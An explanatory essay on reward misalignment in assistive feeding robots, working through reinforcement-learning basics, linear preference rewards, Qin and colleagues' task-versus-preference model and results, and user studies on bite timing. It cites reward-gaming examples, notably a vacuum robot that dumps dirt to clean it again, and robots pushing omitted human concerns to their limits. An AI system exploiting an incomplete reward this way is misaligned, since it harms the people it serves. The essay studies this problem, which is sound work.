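# Reward misalignment between a person and an assistive robot: how the problem is formalised

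## Rewards, policies and the example of a feeding robot

An assistive robot physically helps people with everyday activities such as eating, drinking, dressing and washing. Engineers often train these robots by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine tries actions, receives a score for each result, and over many trials shifts towards actions that score higher. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. For example, if the score rises when food reaches the person's mouth, the robot learns to bring food there.

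The person being fed usually cares about more than that, and may mind spills or a spoon that presses on the gums. In principle, one can write such concerns into a second function, the human reward r_H, which scores the robot's behaviour by what the person values. The robot reward, r_R, is the function that the robot's training or planning maximises. Reward misalignment is a difference between r_H and r_R. It can occur in a robot that has no faults, because better sensors and more training make the robot better at maximising r_R, whatever r_R contains.

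In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised making certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want when we cannot effectively interfere with the machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. A feeding robot moves slowly, but a user who can neither turn their head away nor push the arm aside is in much the same position. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) counts Wiener's article among the earliest explanations of the problem. The paper introduced assistance games, in which the human reward scores both players but only the person knows it. It also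 repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning has a small standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in its general form. An agent, here the robot, interacts with an environment, here everything else, including the person. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the arm, the spoon, the food and the head are. An action is what the agent does next. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number r(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. The return is the total reward over the whole run, often with later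 rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The robot tries to learn a policy with the highest possible expected return. The return is averaged over possible outcomes because the same action can turn out differently, for instance when the person coughs.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, and the reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a partially observable MDP, the agent does not see the state itself, only observations that carry some information about it. Feeding is partially observable because a camera can locate the person's mouth, but no sensor can measure how much the person minds a spill.

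*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a physics simulation in which robot arms help simulated people with six everyday tasks. In the feeding task, the arm holds a spoon carrying small spheres that represent food. The robot's observations include its own joint positions, the force at the end of the arm, and the position and orientation of the person's head. An action is a small change to the arm's seven joint positions. Each trial lasts 20 seconds, with ten actions per second, for a total of 200 steps. The task part of the reward rises as the spoon approaches the mouth and when food enters it.

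The policy in this simulator is a small neural network, and an untrained network moves the arm more or less at random. Erickson and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which belongs to the policy-gradient methods. These methods run a batch of trials and compare the return that followed each action with a baseline, roughly what the current policy usually achieves. Then they adjust the network. In the simplest version,

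change in parameters ∝ (return − baseline) × gradient of log π(action | observation)

so actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable and actions that led to worse ones become less so. PPO adds a restraint on how far a single update can move the policy. Erickson and colleagues ran 36 simulations side by side, updated the policy every 7,200 steps and stopped after 10 million steps, or 50,000 trials. With a person who held still, the robot with the highest feeding reward then succeeded in 88 of 100 test trials.

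The return is the only term in that update that measures how well a trial went. If the reward covers only food delivery, two trials that deliver the same food at the same moments have equal returns, even if one leaves sauce on the person's chin. Both trials therefore reinforce the robot's actions to the same degree. A quantity that the reward omits has no direct influence on the learned behaviour, but it can have an indirect one. Food that lands on the chin has missed the mouth, so a reward for delivery alone discourages some spills, but only to the extent that they reduce the amount of food delivered.

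Omitting a quantity from the reward is also different from penalising it. If being gentle did not lower the rest of the reward, a robot with no term for force would have no reason to be either rough or gentle. The problem arises when the omitted quantity competes with one that the reward includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model of this situation. A person cares about L attributes of the world, each with a lower limit, and resources are scarce, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only some of the L attributes. The paper's first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its limit, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise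 an included one and score higher, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the gains on the mentioned attributes may be worth the losses on the rest. The theorem depends heavily on scarcity. Some scarcity seems a safe assumption for feeding, because a careful approach to the mouth takes longer than a quick one.

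### Features, weights and linear rewards

Anyone who wants a reward to include spills or comfort has to measure them. A feature, written φ, is a measured aspect of behaviour, such as the amount of food that lands on the person or the force on the lips. A weight, written w, says how much the feature counts. The usual way to combine them is a linear reward, which scores a trajectory ξ (the full course of one run) by a weighted sum:

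R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_kφ_k(ξ)

Here φ₁(ξ) is the total of the first feature along the trajectory, and likewise for the other features. Recent work on robots that learn from people still starts from this form. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to express how a person wants a task performed, where w* denotes the person's true weights, which the robot does not know.

The simulated users in Assistive Gym have a reward of this kind. Erickson and colleagues subtract 0.25 times the speed of the robot's hand, 0.01 times the force it applies away from the mouth, 0.05 times a penalty for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth, and 1.0 times a penalty for food spilled on the person. Each weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies, so the weights alone don't show which terms matter most.

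The ratios between weights carry meaning. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Doubling one weight alone changes how much of one good the person would give up for another. Shi and Knox also defend the linear form because it keeps the computation manageable and the reward readable, and because a designer can build any nonlinearity into the features. For example, the penalty for forces above 10 newtons applies to a hard push but not to a light touch, yet the weighted sum that includes it is linear.

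Choosing the features is often the harder part. Comfort can't be measured directly, so a designer needs a measurable substitute, and two reasonable substitutes can favour different motions. San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, simulated a robot spoon entering a soft model of a human head and defined comfort as low contact force. They varied the spoon's entry angle and depth, and recorded both the peak force and the total over the whole bite. The lowest peak, 2.08 newtons, came from a shallow entry of 50 millimetres at 110 degrees. The lowest total came from a deeper, straight entry of 70 millimetres at 90 degrees, where the peak was 2.89 newtons. San and colleagues preferred the straight entry because they thought a user would probably not notice a difference of less than one newton in the peak. Their choice is sensible, though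 it rests on a simulated head that never moves and has no detailed tongue or lips. Any designer who includes force in a reward has to make a similar choice about how to measure it, and that choice can determine which motion scores best.

A missing feature is a worse problem than a badly measured one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) stresses that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn. If no feature measures the temperature of the soup, no choice of weights can represent a person's dislike of hot soup. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) notes that in changing environments with people in them, it is often unrealistic to assume that designers know the relevant features before deployment.

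### Three motions and three users

A feeding robot illustrates the main ideas. It can deliver a spoonful in three ways: Fast, Steady and Slow. Fast scores 10 on the task, with 3 units of spill and 2 of force. Steady scores 9, with 1 unit of each. Slow scores 8, with no spill or force. Each motion is a complete trajectory, so the example involves one choice among three rather than 200 separate steps.

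Three people use the robot. All of them want the food, and they differ in how much they mind the rest:

r_H = task score − (spill weight × spill) − (force weight × force)

User A has a spill weight of 2 and a force weight of 0, so A strongly dislikes spills and doesn't mind pressure. User B hardly minds either, with a weight of 0.1 for both. User C is between them on spills, with a weight of 0.5, and has a force weight of 0.2. The task score has a weight of 1 for all three users, so for C one unit of spill is as bad as losing half a point on the task.

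| Motion | Task score | Spill | Force | Human reward, A | Human reward, B | Human reward, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Steady | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Slow is best for A, Fast for B and Steady for C. For C, switching from Fast to Steady loses one point on the task but avoids 2 units of spill and 1 of force, which C values at 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. Switching from Steady to Slow loses another point but avoids only 1 unit of each, which C values at 0.7, a net loss of 0.3.

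A robot with only the task reward compares 10, 9 and 8 and chooses Fast for all three people. Fast is the best available motion for B, so watching B's meals would not reveal that the robot's reward is incomplete. C gets 8.1 when 8.3 was possible, and A gets 4 when 8 was possible. The literature calls this loss regret. The robot reward differs from the human reward in all three cases, but the regret is zero for B, 0.2 for C and 4 for A, which is half of what A could have had.

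Adding the missing features does not by itself fix this. Suppose the designer builds spill and force into the robot reward but takes the weights from B. The robot then compares 9.5, 8.8 and 8 and chooses Fast again, so A is no better off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and reaches a more drastic conclusion, that under some conditions a catastrophic stand-in for the true objective can exist even when the agent takes into account all the attributes that people care about.

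Slow is not a safe default either, because B would get 8 when 9.5 was possible. The scores in the table are invented, but people who use feeding robots seem to care about both efficiency and comfort. In tests on a real robot, Belkhale (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, found that users significantly preferred a method that balanced the two to one that maximised comfort alone. The idea of users who differ only in their weights comes from *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024), which simulates people with various penalties for spills and force, alongside a robot that has only the task reward.

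If A, B and C sat at the same table in the same posture, the robot's sensors would give the same readings for all three. The numbers that distinguish them appear in r_H but not in r_R. A theory of reward misalignment needs to describe that gap precisely and explain its consequences for the robot's behaviour and for the person who depends on it.

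## A task reward for the robot, a task and preference reward for the person

One way to write the gap down is to split the human reward into two parts and give the robot only one of them. Qin and colleagues do this for an assistive robot and the person it helps. The task reward scores how well the pair gets the job done, such as whether food reaches the mouth. The preference reward scores how the robot does it, such as how much it spills on the way. The person's reward contains both parts and the robot's contains only the task:

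r_H(ξ) = r_task(ξ) + r_pref(ξ; w)

r_R(ξ) = r_task(ξ)

Here ξ is again a trajectory, and w holds the preference weights. Users A, B and C differ only in w. Subtracting the robot's reward from the person's leaves r_pref(ξ; w), so in this model the misalignment is the preference reward.

The person in this model is also an agent. At every time step the person takes an action a_H, such as turning the head, and the robot takes an action a_R. The next state depends on both. Each agent has its own observations, which cover its own body and some information about the other's, and its own policy, π_H or π_R. The weights w are not among the robot's observations. Because both agents influence the run, both expected returns depend on the pair of policies:

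J_H(π_H, π_R) = expected value of r_H(ξ)

J_R(π_H, π_R) = expected value of r_R(ξ)

A robot can therefore perform badly by the person's standard either because of its own policy or because its policy and the person's policy work poorly together. The experiments below depend on this distinction.

### Co-optimisation and its shared reward

Qin and colleagues present their model as a correction to co-optimisation, in which engineers train the robot and a simulated person together on one shared reward. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) used this approach to teach a robot to dress someone. It trains two neural networks, one for each agent, to maximise a single sum:

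maximise over θ_H and θ_R: expected value of Σ r(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t)

where θ_H and θ_R are the parameters of the two networks. Erickson and colleagues then applied co-optimisation to five of the tasks in Assistive Gym. Their symbols are easy to confuse with Qin's. They write r_H for the preference part alone and r_R for the task part, and they train both agents on the sum. A co-optimised robot thus loses points for a spill at exactly the rate at which the simulated person minds it.

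Erickson and colleagues gave the simulated person just enough strength to lift the head and arm against gravity. The person learned to help, for example by rotating an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath it. For the robot with the highest reward on each task, success in bed bathing rose from 24 per cent with a still person to 81 per cent with a moving one, and success in dressing rose from 26 to 89 per cent. The average gain over the five tasks was 30.4 percentage points. The robot maximised the same full reward in both conditions, so the gain came from the person's movements.

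*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a much faster successor to Assistive Gym, keeps the shared reward and also shows both agents the person's preferences. These cover the ranges of force and speed the person likes, and how much they mind being poked repeatedly. When the agents trained together, adding the preferences to the reward made no meaningful difference to their normalised scores. But performance fell significantly when robots trained with only five simulated partners, those with the strongest preferences about speed, were tested with 625 others. Almost all of the fall came from poor adaptation to the new preferences. If the robots could still see those preferences, as the benchmark's design implies, the cause was too little variety in training. The gap shrank considerably with more training partners, or with partners drawn evenly from the whole population.

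Qin and colleagues make a more basic objection to co-optimisation. A robot in someone's home can't observe the weights, so training it on the shared reward gives it information that nobody could supply in practice.

### Learning the missing part

The split between task and preference is older than the two-reward model. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, start from the observation that an engineer may not know how firm a handshake someone likes but does know how to make a robot shake hands. In their version of the Assistive Gym feeding task, the engineer writes a crude task reward, which is just minus the distance between spoon and mouth. The robot learns the rest from comparisons. It shows a teacher two complete trajectories, the teacher picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward that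 agrees with the teacher's choices. The robot then trains on

r_train = λ_t × r_task + r_learned

where λ_t starts high and falls to zero over the course of training. The crude reward gets the spoon near the mouth early on, when the comparisons give little guidance, and then fades out so that it does not distort the final behaviour. In simulation this did almost as well as training on the true reward and clearly better than comparisons alone. It also held up when the teacher gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time. But the teacher was a program that looked up the true reward, and it answered 50,000 queries. No user of a feeding robot could do that.

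Qin and colleagues add two modules to a robot that trains with PPO. Both modules learn without queries, from the runs that the robot collects anyway.

The anticipation module predicts how the person will move. It receives the recent joint positions of both agents and outputs the person's joint positions over the next k steps. Its training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual positions. The robot's policy then takes the prediction as an additional input:

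a_R = π_R(o_R, predicted human positions)

The module predicts 10 steps ahead during the first 50 steps of a run, 8 during the next 50, and 5 after that. At ten steps per second, that is one second ahead while the arm is far away and half a second ahead near the mouth. The module does not estimate what the person values or change the robot's reward.

The utility module estimates w. It adapts a method from Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. In that work a person steers a robot arm through a demonstration of what they want. Palan and colleagues assume that people choose better trajectories more often, but not always, so that the probability of a demonstration ξ is proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)). Here w·Φ(ξ) is the usual weighted sum of features, and β measures how reliably the person picks good trajectories.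 All weight vectors of length at most 1 start out equally likely. After n demonstrations, the robot's belief becomes

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξ_n) ∝ exp(β Σ w·Φ(ξ_i))

Palan and colleagues then refine this belief by asking the person to rank trajectories. Fifteen people each spent about 30 minutes trying the method on a physical arm. They rated it better at learning what they wanted than a method that used demonstrations alone.

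The utility module keeps the step from trajectories to weights and leaves out the person's demonstrations and rankings. At regular intervals it

- takes trajectories that the current robot and the simulated person produced together,
- computes the spill and force features of each one,
- draws candidate weights that fit those features, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a complicated distribution,
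- averages the new estimate with earlier ones.

The robot then trains on

r_R(ξ) = r_task(ξ) + r_pref(ξ; ŵ)

where ŵ is the estimate of w. A further rule scales the estimated part by the robot's recent success rate, so that the robot learns to deliver food before it learns to deliver it gently. If ŵ equalled w, the two rewards would be the same and the misalignment would be gone.

The simulated person trains on the true r_H throughout, so the robot can learn about w only from how the person moves. A person who controls little more than their head has few ways to show that they dislike spills. Palan's participants controlled the whole arm and so chose every feature of a demonstration to some extent, whereas in Qin's trajectories the robot causes most of the spilling.

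The published mathematics has a gap at this step. In the preprint, the formula for the estimate is

P(ŵ | ξ, t) = exp(Σ φ_pref(ξ_j))

and w does not appear on the right-hand side. As printed, the formula gives every candidate the same probability and can't favour one over another. In Palan's version the weights multiply the features, which is what lets the trajectories count for some weights and against others. A later formula in the preprint, for the sampler, does include the candidate weights, so the omission is probably a slip in the notation. But the sampler's formula is not the logarithm of Palan's belief either, and anyone who wants to reproduce the method would do better to start from the code.

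### Four simulated users

Qin and colleagues tested the method in Assistive Gym on feeding, drinking and bed bathing. The simulated users differ in how heavily they weight three of Assistive Gym's penalties: spills, force away from the target, and force above 10 newtons.

| Simulated user | Spill | Force away from target | High force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default in Assistive Gym | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
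| Dislikes spills and hard pushes | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Dislikes force most | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Minds little | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Dislikes spills most | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The user who minds little has exactly a tenth of each default weight, so their preferences keep the same proportions as the default user's but count for less relative to the task. Qin and colleagues describe the last user as insensitive to force, although this user's weight for force away from the target is ten times the default.

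The length of ŵ determines how much of the task Qin's robot will give up for a cleaner meal, because the robot adds the estimated preferences to a task reward of fixed size. Palan and colleagues can restrict w to a length of 1 without losing anything, because their robot maximises only w·Φ(ξ), so only the direction of w matters. Qin and colleagues also draw ŵ from a ball of radius 1, but two of these users give spills a weight of 10. Unless the implementation rescales the features or the estimate, the robot would treat a spill as at most a tenth as bad as those two users do.

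These are the results for feeding with the Sawyer robot, averaged over four preference settings. Penalties are points lost, so lower is better.

| Training | Reward the robot maximises | Human reward | Spill penalty | Force penalty | High-force penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, co-optimised | task + true preferences | 115.992 | 0.406 | 0.756 | 2.102 | 100% |
| PPO, misaligned | task | 109.063 | 2.668 | 1.421 | 4.645 | 98.8% |
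| Anticipation module only | task | 118.211 | 2.901 | 0.689 | 4.642 | 98.8% |
| Both modules | task + estimated preferences | 118.656 | 0.654 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 100% |

Removing the preferences from the robot's reward lowered the human reward by 6.9 points. Using both modules together raised it by 9.6 points, to slightly above the co-optimised score.

Qin and colleagues give the high-force penalty of plain PPO as 18.581 in their comparison of modules, but as 4.645 in their main results, for what is otherwise the same row. The larger number is four times the smaller one, and there were four preference settings, so 18.581 looks like a total that someone forgot to divide by four. The anticipation module's penalty is 4.642, which is a large improvement on 18.581 but almost none on 4.645. However, 4.642 may also be an undivided total, in which case the average would be about 1.2.

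The method also beat plain PPO on the other tasks and robots, in runs that seem to involve a single type of user. In drinking, the spill penalty fell from 53 to 16.5. In bed bathing, success rose from 15 to 60 per cent. In feeding, human reward rose by 26.9 points with the Jaco arm, 10.6 with Baxter, 8.8 with Sawyer and 3.1 with the PR2.

### How much of the loss comes from the reward

Qin and colleagues conclude that misalignment makes the task harder and lowers both success and human reward. Comparing the two PPO rows gives some support for this. If the penalties are in the same units as the total, the three penalties account for 5.5 of the 6.9 points lost, as one would expect if the robot had stopped taking spills and force into account. The evidence on success is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with 20 test runs for each type of user, in which case 98.8 per cent would mean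 one failure in 80.

The method beat co-optimisation, which is hard to reconcile with this reading. The co-optimised agents train directly on r_H. If they had found the best pair of policies for that reward, no other pair with the same abilities could have scored higher. So either the training stopped short of the best pair, or the anticipation module gave the robot an ability that the co-optimised robot lacked. Both explanations are plausible. The module supplies a record of past movements, which a plain network that sees only the present moment can't reconstruct. Co-optimisation also falls short in Erickson's results. The Baxter robot scored 225.4 when scratching the itch of a person who kept still, but only 83.3 with a co-optimised partner, who could in principle have learned to keep nearly still too.

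Qin and colleagues attribute the result to better modelling of the person's behaviour, and their comparison of modules supports this. The anticipation module alone raised the human reward from 109.063 to 118.211 while the robot still had only the task reward. This gain of 9.1 points is larger than the 6.9 points that plain PPO lost to misalignment. Predicting where the mouth will be is useful whatever the person's preference about spills. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* likewise reports that training a robot's internal representation to predict human actions helps it to assist new partners.

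Testing a robot with both the anticipation module and the true human reward would separate the two effects. Without that test, it is unclear how large a drop misalignment causes for a robot that predicts movement well. The drop might be smaller than 6.9 points, because a robot that meets the mouth accurately has fewer accidents to begin with, or larger, because a more capable robot can gain more on the task by being rough.

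The utility module changed the total by only 0.4 points, but it changed the robot's behaviour much more. The spill penalty fell from 2.901 to 0.654 and the high-force penalty from 4.642 to 0.319. If those are points of human reward, the three penalties together improved by 6.8 points, and the rest of the reward must have fallen by 6.3. (If 4.642 is an undivided total, the figures are 3.3 and 2.9.) The robot apparently gave up some task score to be cleaner and gentler, which left the simulated users about as well off as before. Another person would have gained or lost from this trade depending on whether they minded spills more or less than the simulated users do. The total alone therefore understates the module's effect, although in the model it is the measure the person cares about.

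It is unclear how far to trust differences of this size, because the tables have no error bars. With the reward held fixed, replacing PPO with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience, lowered the human reward by 22 points. MADDPG, an algorithm designed for several agents that learn at once, scored −125.921 and almost never fed anyone. In one series of runs, changing how the utility module averages old and new estimates moved the score between 103.7 and 113.7, with no steady trend. The choice of algorithm and a minor setting can each affect the score more than the misalignment the experiment was designed to measure. I expect the fall in spills to appear again if the experiment is repeated, since it appears in several of the comparisons, but the ranking of the top three rows may change.

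### A team problem or a game

Qin and colleagues call their model a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members observe different things. In the usual definition, given by Hinckeldey and colleagues, the agents have separate actions and observations but share one team reward R(s, a). Each pair of policies therefore has a single score, and the optimal pair is the one with the highest score.

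When r_H and r_R differ, each pair of policies gives the two agents separate returns, and the best pair for one agent may not be the best for the other. The model is then a partially observable stochastic game. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be bad for both agents, as an invented example shows. A robot can feed a person quickly or gently, and the person can lean in or sit back. The robot's reward is the task score, and the person's reward is the task score minus 2 for each unit of spill.

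| | Robot is quick | Robot is gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Person leans in | task 10, spill 3: robot 10, person 4 | task 9, spill 0: robot 9, person 9 |
| Person sits back | task 7, spill 1: robot 7, person 5 | task 6, spill 0: robot 6, person 6 |

The robot scores one point more by being quick, whatever the person does. If the robot is quick, the person gets 5 by sitting back and 4 by leaning in. The only equilibrium is therefore a quick robot and a person who sits back, where the robot gets 7 and the person 5. Both would get 9 if the robot were gentle and the person leaned in. The misaligned reward lowers the robot's own task score here, because the person sits back to protect themselves. If both shared the reward r_H, the best pair of actions would be for the robot to be gentle and the person to lean in, and neither would have a reason to deviate.

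In Qin's training procedure, PPO updates the robot on r_R and the simulated person on r_H at the same time. Each agent therefore learns with a partner that keeps changing, and the two are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, let alone a good one. The simulated person's policy can also differ from one row of the results to the next. A score of 109.063 is the result for a robot and the simulated person trained with it, so part of the gap between rows may come from the person's behaviour.

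The abstract of Qin and colleagues' journal version (*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2025) instead describes the problem as misalignment in human and robot "observations". Taken literally, that is a different model, in which r_H scores both agents but only the person observes w. The Dec-POMDP label fits this model because the agents share a reward but have unequal information, as in assistance games. If told the true weights, a robot that maximises r_task would use them only to predict the person's movements, whereas one that maximises r_H would start to spill less. Unlike assistance games, hidden-utility games keep two separate rewards and make the partner's private.

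### Known features, added preferences and trained users

The robot in Qin's model can already measure spills, misplaced force and high force, so the utility module has to find only the weights on these three features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested what happens to Palan's method when the robot is missing a feature. Five hundred simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. When the robot had all three relevant features, methods like Palan's did as well as or better than a method that learned the reward without a list of features, but they did worse when one feature was missing.

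Lists of features can be incomplete even in simulators. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) notes that the original reward for itch scratching in Assistive Gym misses some unwanted behaviour, such as the robot swinging its arm and touching the person where it shouldn't. The paper adds a penalty for contact anywhere but the person's arms. As with the hot soup, changing the weights on the original features could not have expressed this preference.

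Adding r_pref to r_task also assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the task and each preference, so that enough extra food makes up for any amount of force. Someone with a sore mouth might have a limit on force beyond which no amount of food would compensate, or might mind a spill on a clean shirt but not on a bib. A designer can build such cases into the features, but has to know about them beforehand. The sum also assumes that the task reward is correct. Qin's model gives the person and the robot the same reward for delivering food, but a person who has had enough to eat doesn't want more.

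The users are neural networks trained with PPO to maximise r_H, so they have no habits from earlier meals, don't get tired and can't complain. Qin and colleagues name the reliance on simulation as a limitation and suggest spoken or other explicit communication as future work. The journal abstract claims better "human preference alignment in simulated environments", a more careful wording than the preprint's "user satisfaction". *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* offers a cleaner design that still needs no human subjects. It co-optimises a robot and a person, then keeps the person's policy as a synthetic user and trains a new robot to assist that user. If every condition used the same frozen users, a difference in human reward would at least have to come from the robot.

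## Why the two rewards differ in assistive work

Qin and colleagues chose their simulated users' preferences, so evidence about real users comes from people who live with assistive robots or help to test them. Most studies with these people didn't train a robot on a reward, so they don't directly measure the difference between r_H and r_R. Some show that people value something that a reward for finishing the task leaves out, which means a robot with only that reward is misaligned. Others show only that people want different things, which leads to misalignment when a single r_R has to serve everyone, as it did for users A, B and C.

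### What designers leave out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists call a contract complete if it fixes what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, so that the worker's interests match the employer's. Real contracts are incomplete because their drafters can't think of every situation, writing down the ones they do think of takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term if nobody can verify whether the worker kept it. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

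People who design rewards face similar obstacles. They overlook situations, they run out of engineering time, and current learning methods cannot handle some of what users value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts cause less trouble among people because law, custom and conscience supply the missing terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that earns reward only for boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that aligned systems will need some way to consult norms outside their reward. The analogy with contracts is a good reason to expect gaps in a robot's reward, but it can't be used to estimate their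 size.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, lists 15 things that a designer of a feeding robot might overlook. The team compiled the list with a community researcher who had quadriplegia. It includes a user who coughs, a user who gets drawn into a conversation, food that falls off the fork, and voice control that fails in a noisy room. It also includes a user who no longer wants the bite. In that case, a reward for getting food into the mouth favours what the person doesn't want, so the robot's reward differs from the person's.

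Designers may foresee a concern but have only a poor way to measure it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. For reward design, this suggests weakening a well-measured term when it would otherwise overwhelm a badly measured one.

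In the feeding example, suppose the robot's reward penalises spills, but only at a weight of 0.3 because the spill sensor is unreliable. Fast, Steady and Slow then score 9.1, 8.7 and 8, and the robot still chooses Fast. If the designer multiplies the task score by 0.2, the scores become 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6, and the robot chooses Slow, which is best for user A but worst for user B. Multiplying the spill weight by five would lead to the same choice, because only the ratio of the two weights matters. In this example, the advice amounts to giving a poor measure more weight than its quality seems to deserve. The advice doesn't help if the reward has no term for comfort. A teacher on a fixed salary may still care about creativity, but a robot whose reward has only one term makes the same choice however small that term is.

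### The right moment for a bite

A count of delivered bites also leaves out their timing. In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) tried to time bites using a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat, which together pick up head movements, chewing and talking. They recorded 14 people without impairments eating with a commercial feeding robot, and trained a small neural network to predict the seconds until the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth while the prediction is below a threshold and otherwise stops. Users can set the threshold on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher threshold makes the robot more assertive.

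Padmanabha and colleagues then compared this wearable method with two simpler ones. One fed people every 45 seconds, and the other waited until they turned towards a camera and opened their mouth. Fifteen people without impairments sat in a wheelchair, with straps to restrict their movement, and tried each method for three bites alone and three in company. When they ate alone, 13 of the 15 said the wearable method's timing was right on average, compared with 9 for the open-mouth method and none for the fixed interval.

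A reward that counted bites would give all three methods the same score if every bite arrived, although the people eating clearly preferred some methods to others. Discounting later rewards would penalise late bites, but it would also favour bites that arrive while the person is still chewing. The study is therefore good evidence that the two rewards differ, but it probably exaggerates how bad a fixed schedule is. Everyone who ate alone found 45 seconds too long, and a shorter interval might have done better.

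### Differences between people and between meals

Padmanabha and colleagues also tested the wearable method at home with two people with motor impairments, who could choose their own threshold. A man with a spinal cord injury used the least assertive setting, and a woman with multiple sclerosis used the most assertive one. Both enjoyed the meals. The woman had tried three settings, but the man had tried only the one he used and might have been just as happy with another, so their choices may not reflect different preferences.

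*Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports similar variety. Eleven people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, tested a semi-autonomous arm that could serve a drink or scratch an itch. Most found it easy to operate and felt safe, but they disagreed about its speed and about whether they would rather have a person help them. Together, the two studies show that a designer who chooses one speed or one level of assertiveness for everyone will choose wrongly for some users, though neither study shows that a robot had the wrong reward.

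The same person can also want different things at different meals. In the comparison of bite timing, all 15 participants found the open-mouth method's timing appropriate when they ate alone, and only 8 found the fixed interval appropriate. When they ate while talking to a researcher, 11 found the open-mouth method appropriate and 13 the fixed interval. The order reversed, apparently because turning to a camera and opening one's mouth interrupts a conversation.

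Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, found a comparable change among ten people with mobility impairments. The participants preferred to give the robot spoken commands when they ate alone, but in company they preferred to use a web page on a tablet, presumably because speaking to the robot interrupts conversation.

To include this in the model, the human reward needs another input, the setting c:

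r_H(ξ, c) = r_task(ξ) + r_pref(ξ; w(c))

Suppose someone has user C's weights at home and user A's weights in a restaurant, and eats half their meals in each. Steady is the best motion at home, and Slow is the best in the restaurant. A robot that can't tell the settings apart must use one motion for both. Slow has the highest average, at 8, compared with 7.65 for Steady and 6.05 for Fast. If the robot uses Slow, the person loses 0.3 points at every meal at home compared with Steady. A robot that recognised restaurants could avoid this loss if it also knew the weights for each setting.

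Eating at a restaurant may require changing more than the reward's weights. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people who need help with eating to imagine an ideal meal out with a robot. They used an image generator to create storyboards of family dinners, brunches with friends and business meals. The participants wanted several ways to instruct the robot, discreet responses from it, and help with more than feeding. One participant often doesn't eat while at a restaurant with friends and takes her food home instead. A reward for delivered bites would capture none of the value she gets from these meals.

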